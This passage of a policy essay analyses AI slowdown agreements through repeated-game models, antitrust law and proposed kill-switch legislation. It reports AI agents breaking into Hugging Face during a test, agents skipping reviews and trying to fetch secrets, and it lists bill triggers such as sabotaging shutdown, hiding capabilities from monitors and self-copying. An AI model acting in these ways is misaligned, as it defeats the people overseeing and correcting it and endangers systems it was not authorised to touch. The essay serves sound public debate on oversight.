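The numerator is what a developer gains by cheating for one period, and the denominator is the difference between its payoff while cheating and its payoff after the others respond. With a weight of 0.6, keeping the promise is worth 7.5 and breaking it is worth 6.5, so the agreement holds.

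That calculation assumes the other developer notices a breach at once. If a breach goes unseen for four periods, the cheater collects 5 four times before its payoff falls to 1. The condition becomes w⁴ ≥ 0.5, so the weight must be at least about 0.84. At a weight of 0.6, cheating is now worth 11.2, compared with 7.5 for halting.

| Periods before the other developer responds | Lowest weight at which halting holds |
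|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Faster detection helps more here than harsher punishment. If a detected breach led to a payoff of 0 instead of 1, the requirement for detection after four periods would fall only from 0.84 to 0.80. Catching the breach after one period would lower it to 0.5. This is why Amodei put the evaluators before the agreement.

The weight also depends on how long the race will last. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a two-player race of at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Under that rule, even a perfectly patient player can give the next round a weight of only 0.8. In the example above, a weight of 0.8 supports an agreement if breaches are detected within three periods, but not if detection takes four. Similarly, the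 closer developers believe the decisive stage of AI development is, the less they fear later retaliation.

The arrangement becomes more fragile with more developers. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes a "conditionally safe" strategy for a race among many teams. A team that follows it develops safely in the first round, and afterwards only if every team did so in the round before. The team loses only one round of progress to a rival that never cooperates. But one breach is enough to set everyone racing, and Altman has acknowledged that some companies may not agree to slow down at all.

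Amodei's preference for slowing over stopping makes some sense in this light. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* quotes him arguing that a participant loses little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". A mild limit leaves less to gain by cheating. If the payoff from racing against a restrained rival were 4 instead of 5, the required weight would fall from a half to a third. But a small breach of a mild limit is presumably harder to notice than a full training run during a full halt.

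### Why a decisive lead breaks the agreement

In the model, the others punish a cheater by racing again, which gives everyone a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 they would get by halting together. But a cheater might use its head start to get so far ahead that nobody can catch it. It would then keep its payoff of 5 however hard the others raced.

In the same example, suppose that a breach is noticed after one period but has a probability q of producing a lead of this kind. The required weight becomes 0.5/(1 − q), which is about 0.67 if q is a quarter. If q is a half or more, no developer that prefers a payoff now to the same payoff later will keep its promise.

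The *Falling Behind* experiment includes a version of this. A player moves forward one step in a safe round and one and a half in an unsafe round. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100 units, so the extra half step from one unsafe round can be enough to win the whole prize. However, the winner risks losing its whole payoff, and that risk rises with the share of rounds it played unsafely.

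Recursive self-improvement could make a decisive lead more likely, since a company with better automated AI researchers might use them to widen its lead. This is a problem for supporters of an agreement, because the danger that makes them want one also weakens the threat that would deter parties from breaking it.

But a decisive lead is worth having only if the leader can control what it has built. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both states suffer. A safe win is worth 1. The harm from losing control, C, can be much larger than 1, because extinction would outweigh any strategic gain.

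This gives each state two tipping points. At the lower one, it will pause if its rival pauses. At the higher one, it will pause even while its rival races. For two equally capable states, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these values of C:

| Setting | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
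| Winner takes all, moderate technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| A safe loser keeps 30% of the prize, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues call the range between the two values the Trust world. In the first row, a state in this range thinks losing control would be three times as bad as winning would be good, and it will race if the other state races and pause if the other pauses. Two such states don't want to cheat each other. Each only needs to believe that the other will stop, so a conditional commitment is the right tool. Below the lower value, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Above the higher value, neither state needs an agreement.

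Roussel and colleagues describe the present as still dominated by competition. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model also assigns no penalty to delay. Two states that pause together still get the full prize in the end, so the model leaves out what a government that wants new medicines sooner would lose by waiting. It also covers only a single contest between two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a pause.

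Still, the model is a counterexample to the claim that racing is always the rational choice. Whether racing is rational depends on how bad governments think a loss of control would be, and they disagree about that.

### The antitrust obstacle

American developers that agreed to slow down together could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

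The choice between the two will probably decide the case. Holland & Knight thinks no safety justification is likely to save an agreement that a court classes as a naked restriction on output. The firm adds that wording matters, because a court would see a promise to slow capability development collectively very differently from a promise to invest in safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

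Alaga and Schuett had foreseen the difficulty and described four versions of their scheme. Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of each:

| Version | What developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to commission outside tests, report failures to one another and pause | Considerable; a court could find it illegal *per se* |
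| Mutual auditor | Each signs separately with the same auditor, and pauses when its own or a rival's model fails | Still resembles a joint restriction on output, but with a better argument for the rule of reason |
| Pausing requirement | They obey a law that requires a pause | None |

Without a new law, the version of a slowdown agreement with the least antitrust risk also gives rivals the least assurance that the others will comply. Economists use the same repeated-game model to explain how cartels hold together. Like a cartel, a slowdown agreement needs a common limit, a way to detect cheating and a threat of retaliation. Making the agreement more effective therefore also makes it look more like the collusion that Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids.

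The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees that research joint ventures are judged under antitrust law's rule of reason, but Felstead thinks it may not cover development pauses because it excludes output restrictions. He suggests that Congress add a narrow exception for pauses tied to specific dangers, with a time limit and a transparent, reviewable process. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating how it would respond to a proposed arrangement. Support from officials would protect developers only partly, because private plaintiffs can also bring antitrust cases.

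Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and mentioned government mediation or "waivers of antitrust restrictions" in a footnote. Altman replied two days later that companies did not need legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. According to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*, he also hinted that the heads of the leading companies were already talking privately, and said they would need Washington's help for international coordination.

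On 18 September, four consumers filed a proposed class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. The alleged victims include people who pay for AI subscriptions, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

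The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes their argument that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say Amodei's essay was the offer, his rivals' replies were the acceptance, and the confirmation came on 15 September, when OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent, but they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

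Felstead, writing ten months before the suit, notes that an agreement is the key element of a Section 1 case and that courts have declined to treat tacit coordination as one. The companies could therefore say in their defence that they discussed safety but that each decided its own pauses. OpenAI's halt in August and Anthropic's pretraining delay fit that defence well because they had different causes and came months apart. If a court did find an agreement, the companies could ask for the rule of reason, arguing that judges have no experience with arrangements of this kind.

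Lehane's remark makes the first defence harder to argue, although working together on safety isn't the same as agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs would presumably also need to show that customers got worse products than they otherwise would have, and all four companies were still competing hard that autumn. No court had tested the complaint's claims when Stan reported on it two days after the filing.

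Even if the suit fails, it could discourage an agreement, because it turns executives' public statements about slowing down into evidence. Companies also use public statements to signal to rivals that they will stop if the rivals do.

Others oppose a waiver on principle. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would be writing the rules for everyone, the Los Angeles Times reported. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on technology, told the companies that if they were serious about slowing down, they should do it without asking permission. Altman had anticipated such objections, saying on a podcast over the summer that the hard part was finding a way to slow down without shutting out competitors or appearing to collude, according to Inc. Russia.

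### Agreements between states

An agreement among American companies would leave out Chinese developers, so its supporters want governments to join in. Amodei described four levels of agreement with authoritarian governments, from easiest to hardest. The first would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. The second would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The third would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and a developer that reached it would have to wait. The fourth would limit the overall rate of AI development and is the only one that could require a full pause.

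Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

The same article applies the model by Roussel and colleagues to Amodei's essay. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement with it. This fits the model's Subversion scenario, in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The article argues that Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

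In the model, a wider gap makes the laggard less willing to pause. In a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, the laggard would join a pause only if the harm from losing control reached a threshold, which rises from 1.6 at parity towards 4.2 as the gap grows. But a wider gap also makes the laggard less likely to win by racing. Chip controls could therefore make an agreement harder to reach but a breach less dangerous, and Amodei seems willing to accept that trade-off.

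Neither government welcomed his plan in September. Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". In the model, this amounts to setting the winner's advantage at its maximum, where states have the least reason to pause. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that a slowdown was possible in theory, but that the necessary cooperation between countries was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

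Amodei has never said clearly whether he would accept a pause that bound everyone. When he rejected a pause in November, one of his reasons was that authoritarian states might get ahead. The blogger Zvi replied that this is an argument against pausing without China, and that Amodei should say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties. The answer matters because a leader who would halt if others did needs an agreement and a way to check it. A promise from Beijing would not sway a leader who would carry on regardless, because he also wants the benefits of AI sooner or trusts his own company to build it safely.

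In November, Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain were among the first governments to endorse a declaration led by France, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere also signed, according to Global News. The signatories support a common framework for managing risk, the principle that everyone involved in AI is responsible and accountable for their part, and more sharing of information about major threats. They plan to create a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that readers can compare models, and "early warning systems" for serious cyber incidents and losses of control.

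The declaration is not binding, and none of its three areas includes a duty to halt. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its contents but said that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Its warning systems might still help a later agreement, because governments that hear quickly about a loss of control have a shared reason to stop. But the systems would not reveal a developer that quietly kept training during a halt and had no incident to report.

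## The case for a legal power to order a halt

A promise to halt binds only the developers that make it, and only while they want to keep it. Supporters of a legal power conclude that a public authority must be able to order a developer to stop, regardless of what it has promised. In his November essay, Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". He welcomed the White House Accord but, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), argued that the public is at risk if even one company breaks its voluntary commitments.

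A law also changes the incentives that make agreements fragile. In the earlier example of two developers, each gets 3 if both halt, but one that races while the other halts gets 5. A penalty worth more than 2 removes the gain from racing, even if the contest lasts a single period and neither developer trusts the other. If the authorities catch only half of breaches, the penalty must be worth more than 4. A law still needs verification, but it can deter impatient developers who don't fear retaliation. A law also removes the antitrust problem.

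### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic used to support mainly laws that made developers disclose their safety practices. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei decided after the company's Mythos model that disclosure was no longer enough. Earlier in 2026, the company proposed compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and a government agency that could block or withdraw a model posing unacceptable risk. Amodei cited the Federal Aviation Administration as an example, because aircraft must pass technical inspections before they enter service.

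The November essay extends the power to block from finished models to training. InfoCom and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describe its five principles for legislation:

1. Risk assessment: a developer assesses a model's dangers before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed outside bodies test the model, and the government can block it if it is unsafe.
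3. Embedded evaluators: frontier developers have to admit them.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement: the developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve later ones.
5. Pacing the frontier: safeguards have to keep up with capabilities. The authorities can block training or release if a model passes certain limits without matching progress in safety and security.

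The waiting period applies to each new model that is powerful enough, even if no one has found it dangerous. Regulators decide only whether to extend it. Blocking a training run is harder, because an official must first judge that capabilities have advanced faster than safeguards.

Amodei has a commercial interest in such a law. Anthropic already follows milder versions of several of these principles, and a law would make its American rivals bear similar costs. But under his proposal, companies would remain liable for harm even if they had met every requirement, and states could set stricter rules than the federal minimum.

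### The AI Kill Switch Act

Amodei's principles are an outline, but members of Congress had already drafted a narrower power in detail in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill's text is timestamped 13 July, about a week before the disclosure, although Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reported concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to that one incident.

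The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that run such a system or a product incorporating one, offer the technology to others (for example, as an online service), and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would revise the definitions every year.

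The law would therefore not cover a company that sells nothing and uses its model only for its own research, however capable the model. Anthropic's earlier framework would close this gap by covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

The Act would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend individual accounts and shut the model down. The secretary could also require milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or returning customers to an earlier version. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, each company would carry out the order itself, and Homeland Security would have no direct access to developers' servers.

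The secretary could give an order after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Its unintended behaviour killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It escaped control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its weights without permission.

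The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower, because it requires that an incident has already happened, and a forecast of danger is never enough. However, three of the four kinds of incident it covers require no injury or damage.

It must also have happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could have argued that this exception applied, because its agents were taking part in a test when they broke in. The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the outcome would have been uncertain.

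Before giving an order, the secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must then act as soon as practicable, keep the weights and operating records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Officials must verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. The bill does not require regular drills, so a company's shutdown mechanism could be tested for the first time in an emergency.

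Every action the bill lists concerns running models or access to them. Because the bill says an order "may include" these actions, a secretary might claim the power to stop a training run too, but the company could object that Congress did not mention that power.

A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill contains no rule on whether the order stays in force during that review, so the court could presumably suspend it.

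Ordinary violations carry a fine of up to $2 million a day, which is more than the roughly $1.4 million a day that the smallest company covered by the law would earn from its models. Defying an emergency order, or breaking the rules on how to carry it out, carries a fine of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. A year of maximum fines would be about 0.6% of Anthropic's value in late November, which was $1.3 trillion. A developer expecting a decisive lead might choose to pay. But the secretary can also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company that ignores a court order risks much more than a daily fine.

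Lieu told CNBC in August that Congress had to pass the bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Like every unfinished bill, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump could veto the bill.

### The Senate's emergency button

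Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a weaker law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to equip it with a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it. If the company refused, the bill would give the government no new power to order a shutdown.

On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can stop. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused, saying another study could cause more delay.

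Paul objected to how broad the requirement was. The House bill's cost and revenue limits largely avoid that problem, although the bill could still apply to a large medical software company whose product runs on someone else's frontier model.

### California's second attempt

California's legislature had passed a shutdown requirement two years earlier. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to build a "full shutdown" capability for the largest models before training them. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy and modified version that the developer controlled. SB 1047 thus covered training, which the House bill's 2026 list omits, but it gave no state official the power to order a shutdown.

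Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public", as quoted in TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. The next year he signed a law that relied mainly on transparency.

Newsom returned to the idea after the summer's hacking incidents. His executive order of 18 September 2026 gave two state agencies until 16 November to produce recommendations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). One subject was a kill switch for frontier models. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) adds that an independent body was to continually verify that the switch worked. Newsom also wanted reporting rules that covered losses of control. The order directed state agencies to do this work and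 placed no new shutdown duty on developers.

Newsom released the resulting report on 18 November after consulting the experts Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Jason Goldman and Gillian Hadfield. Their main addition was a power for the state itself, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises as authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan explains in more detail how it would work.

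To prepare, each developer would first write a protocol for containing a dangerous model and agree on it with its cloud providers. The protocol would include ways to stop training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access. Independent technical bodies would test it regularly, checking among other things that the model cannot resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

The developer must contain a problem as soon as it finds one. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days, or within 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent.

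Officials can issue a binding order to disable the system only if the danger is grave, such as a threat to lives or a major cyberattack, and the developer cannot or will not act. The developer may challenge the order in court, but the order stays in force during the appeal. Otherwise a developer could keep a dangerous model running by prolonging the case. The panel regards a complete shutdown as a last resort.

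Giving the developer the first chance to act preserves the speed and inside knowledge that supporters of self-policing value. But an order achieves nothing by itself if the developer cannot carry it out. This is probably why the protocols involve cloud companies, which can disconnect machines the developer has lost control of.

The panel concedes that it would be hard to disable models already running on servers the developer doesn't control. The tests for self-copying are meant to stop a model from reaching such servers on its own, but they would not help once people had downloaded or stolen the weights.

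The panel also wants the state to be able to limit the use of AI to design new AI, and would make developers disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development. Amodei's waiting period would slow the same process by a fixed amount of time, whereas under the panel's plan the state could impose limits only after finding that the work risked a catastrophe.

Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said the company was encouraged by the report's work on issues such as independent evaluation, but his quoted remarks did not mention the shutdown power.

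Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use these switches, what they would shut off and when. The proposals differ on all three points:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | Newsom's executive order | California panel's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Companies earning $500 million a year from models that cost over $100 million in computing power | Sellers of advanced models in the US | State agencies; frontier developers only if a law follows | Developers of large AI systems |
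| Trigger | Listed incidents that have already occurred | A system becomes uncontrollable | None set | Grave danger, and the developer cannot or will not act |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | The company | Left to the recommendations | The developer first, then state officials |
| What must stop | The running model and access to it | The model | Frontier models, in an emergency | Training, agents and access, as needed |
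| Test of the mechanism | Compliance check after an order | Not in Kennedy's summary | Continuing independent verification | Regular independent tests |
| Appeal | To the secretary, with the order in force; then to a federal court | No government order to appeal | No shutdown order to appeal | To the courts, with the order in force |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Not in Kennedy's summary | None | None named in the governor's announcement |
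| Position in early December 2026 | Introduced in July; lapses in January unless enacted | Fast-track attempt failed in September | Carried out | Awaiting a bill |

### Developers whose computers are elsewhere

A shutdown order is addressed to a company, so it can cover training runs outside the state that issues it. A developer based in San Francisco may train its models in Texas or abroad, but if the people who control the training run work in California, the state can order them to stop it and take the company to court if they refuse. Some of the largest AI companies have their headquarters in California.

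If a company moved its headquarters out of California, the state would have to rely on its power over what companies sell there. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all the farms were in other states. By the same reasoning, California might be able to ban the sale of any model without a tested shutdown mechanism. An order to stop training a new model in Texas is harder to justify this way, because the company has not yet sold that model in California.

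Congress could also take away states' power to order a halt. In 2025, Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, as TIME reported. That risk makes it important that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard, not a maximum.

The federal government can enforce an order against developers anywhere in the United States, but it has less power over foreign ones. The House bill applies to companies regardless of where they are based, and it allows investigations abroad where other laws permit them. A Chinese developer with enough American customers could therefore receive a shutdown order. If it ignored the order, American officials could try to fine it and bar it from the American market, but the model would keep running in China.

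In response, Amodei proposes holding back developers that American law cannot bind. He wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres and guard model weights better. According to InfoCom, he argues that a larger American lead would give companies room to develop their models more carefully. That lead could also make a legal halt less damaging to the companies that obey it, but the order would still not bind anyone else.

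### Whether an agency could act in time

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason it was "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. Amodei made a similar complaint about politics in general in his earlier essay, comparing the political system to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

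For fast emergencies, the reporting deadlines support Thierer's view. OpenAI aims to raise an internal alert within 30 minutes, whereas the U.S. House of Representatives bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The secretary might first hear of a runaway system two weeks after its developer did. Even the California panel's proposed 24 hours is a long time if agents are already breaking into other companies' systems. A developer also can't report what its own monitoring has missed, and METR and Redwood found that such misses could happen at OpenAI.

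The panel's design partly avoids this difficulty because the developer has to deal with the first hours. By the time officials consider an order, they only have to decide whether the danger is continuing and the developer has failed to stop it. They still need information from someone other than the developer, which may insist that everything is under control. An embedded evaluator could provide it.

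In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The episode is good evidence that an agency can block access to a model against its developer's wishes. It is weaker evidence that officials could diagnose a malfunction overnight, because they can block a new product without working out what a running system is doing.

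An agency is better suited to decisions that it can make in advance. Pretraining a frontier model takes weeks or months, so a regulator could study the developer's risk assessment before the run begins. A compulsory waiting period requires even less of officials, because the halt is the default. If they are slow to examine a new model, it stays out of AI research until the wait expires, and they can extend the wait if they need more time. This argument supports Amodei's plan more than the House bill, under which a dangerous model keeps running until the secretary acts.

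Officials must also be willing to use the power. Under the House bill, the secretary "may" give an order, but a secretary serving a president who believes in self-policing might never do so. The halt would then depend on whether one person wanted it, which is also the weakness of a voluntary promise. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar of Texas and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently. That would leave less to official discretion, though someone would still have to decide which models the ban covered.

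## The case against kill switches and slowdown agreements

Half of American adults say AI development should pause, according to polling that Klaassen and Frazier cite. Opponents of kill switches and slowdown agreements are arguing against a popular idea, though many of them accept that AI is dangerous. They object that the power to halt has no clear rules, that politicians would misuse it, that services people rely on would go down, and that foreign rivals would carry on. Some add that such a power would protect the largest companies, or that it would not work.

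### Who decides, what stops and when

The export controls that blocked Anthropic's new models in June 2026 show why Klaassen and Frazier want to know who would use a kill switch, on what and when. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, including for Americans, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

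The article summarises an essay by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that the US government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it, or by what standard. His argument is awkward for opponents of a kill switch law, because if Congress passes nothing, the government still has a kill switch but no rules for using it.

A law can also answer the three questions. In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tried to do this with a short amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would let regulations give a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys, in "an AI security or operational emergency". Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*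 describes the trigger as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security.

The draft names a decision-maker, a target and a trigger, but defines only the decision-maker precisely. "Operational emergency" could describe an ordinary breakdown, and shutting a whole data centre could take down services unrelated to AI. Unclear authority is a good reason to reject a particular draft and write a better one.

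### Political abuse

A government that can switch off a widely used AI system could do so to punish its owner. Opponents can point to a recent case in which a government tried something similar. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) recounts that Anthropic refused to sign a contract with the Pentagon unless the Pentagon promised not to use its technology for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh explains that contractors such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia would then have had to keep Anthropic's models out of their Pentagon work. He thinks the government was entitled to stop buying from Anthropic, but not to threaten to destroy it.

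A shutdown order would be a stronger weapon than a blacklist, because it could stop a company's sales to everyone at once. An official looking for a pretext might soon find one, because an AI system's pursuit of an unintended goal can be enough to trigger an order under the House's AI Kill Switch Act. Miller's *Cyber security* reports that when his company, HelmGuard, began monitoring its own AI agents, it found that they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in unapproved outside software, and that one had tried to fetch secrets from live systems. None of this was malicious, but if such behaviour is common, officials could find a triggering incident at almost any developer, although the bill would still require a proportionate response.

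Supporters of a legal power can point to the Pentagon dispute, in which a federal judge found that the blacklisting was probably unlawful retaliation against Anthropic's speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off*. But both the House bill and the California panel's plan make a company obey an order while challenging it, at least at first, so a wrongful order does damage before a court can overturn it. A law could reduce that damage by making every order expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it.

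Leaving the kill switch with the developer shifts the danger, because it gives a company that is not accountable to voters power over everyone who needs the system. Dwarkesh argues that an army cannot give a private company a kill switch over technology that its operations rely on. A hospital or a bank might object to its AI supplier having one for the same reason.

Reason proposes that nobody hold a switch. Developers would instead train models to respect liberty, so that neither a government nor anyone else could turn them against citizens. This would be attractive if developers knew how to do it reliably. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Without such a plan, training a model to behave well can't replace having a way to stop it.

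### Services that depend on hosted models

A shutdown also hurts people who did nothing wrong. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that one could disrupt daily operations and workflows around the world, and advises organisations to plan for it. The June order is a poor guide to the damage, because it applied to new models that few services can have depended on yet. The faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024 is a better guide, though it had nothing to do with AI. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks.

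Whether a shutdown is worth its cost depends on three quantities. Let S be the harm from the shutdown, D the harm the system would do if it kept running out of control, and p the probability that it would do that harm. Shutting it down is the better choice when

p × D > S.

If D is $10 billion and S is $1 billion, officials should act once they think the probability is above 10%. If more hospitals and payment companies come to rely on the model and S rises to $4 billion, officials need to be more than 40% sure. They would probably wait for more evidence, which could be expensive in a fast-moving emergency.

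However, a model that more services rely on can also do more damage, so D may rise with S. A cyberattack that nobody stops is costly too. Miller notes that attackers cost the retailer Marks & Spencer around £300 million in profit and shut Jaguar Land Rover's factories for more than a month.

The best reply to this objection is to reduce the harm a shutdown would cause. The milder steps in the House bill, such as returning customers to an earlier version of the model, should do less harm than a full shutdown. Hospitals and banks could also keep a second supplier. But an earlier version won't help if it has the same fault, and a second supplier won't help if it uses the same model.

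Some critics fear that the switch itself would be a security weakness. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes this argument against the House bill. In CyberScoop, another opponent compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that came with a spare key for the US government, and writes, "You don't secure a system by building a way to break into it." An attacker who took control of the switch could cut off every service that used the model.

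The comparison fits a law that gives officials direct access to a developer's servers better than the House bill, under which each company would carry out the order itself. Companies can already turn off their own servers, so the bill would not create that power. A forged order or a stolen password would still be a risk, particularly if the law required the company to act within minutes.

### Rivals abroad

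If one country halts, others may carry on. *Reason* argues that a moratorium would hand America's rivals "a dangerous advantage". President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a priority, and in September he dismissed the need for international guardrails, writing that AI needed only "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts his position with that of British prime minister Andy Burnham. But Burnham's government had also argued that month that other countries might carry on if one halted.

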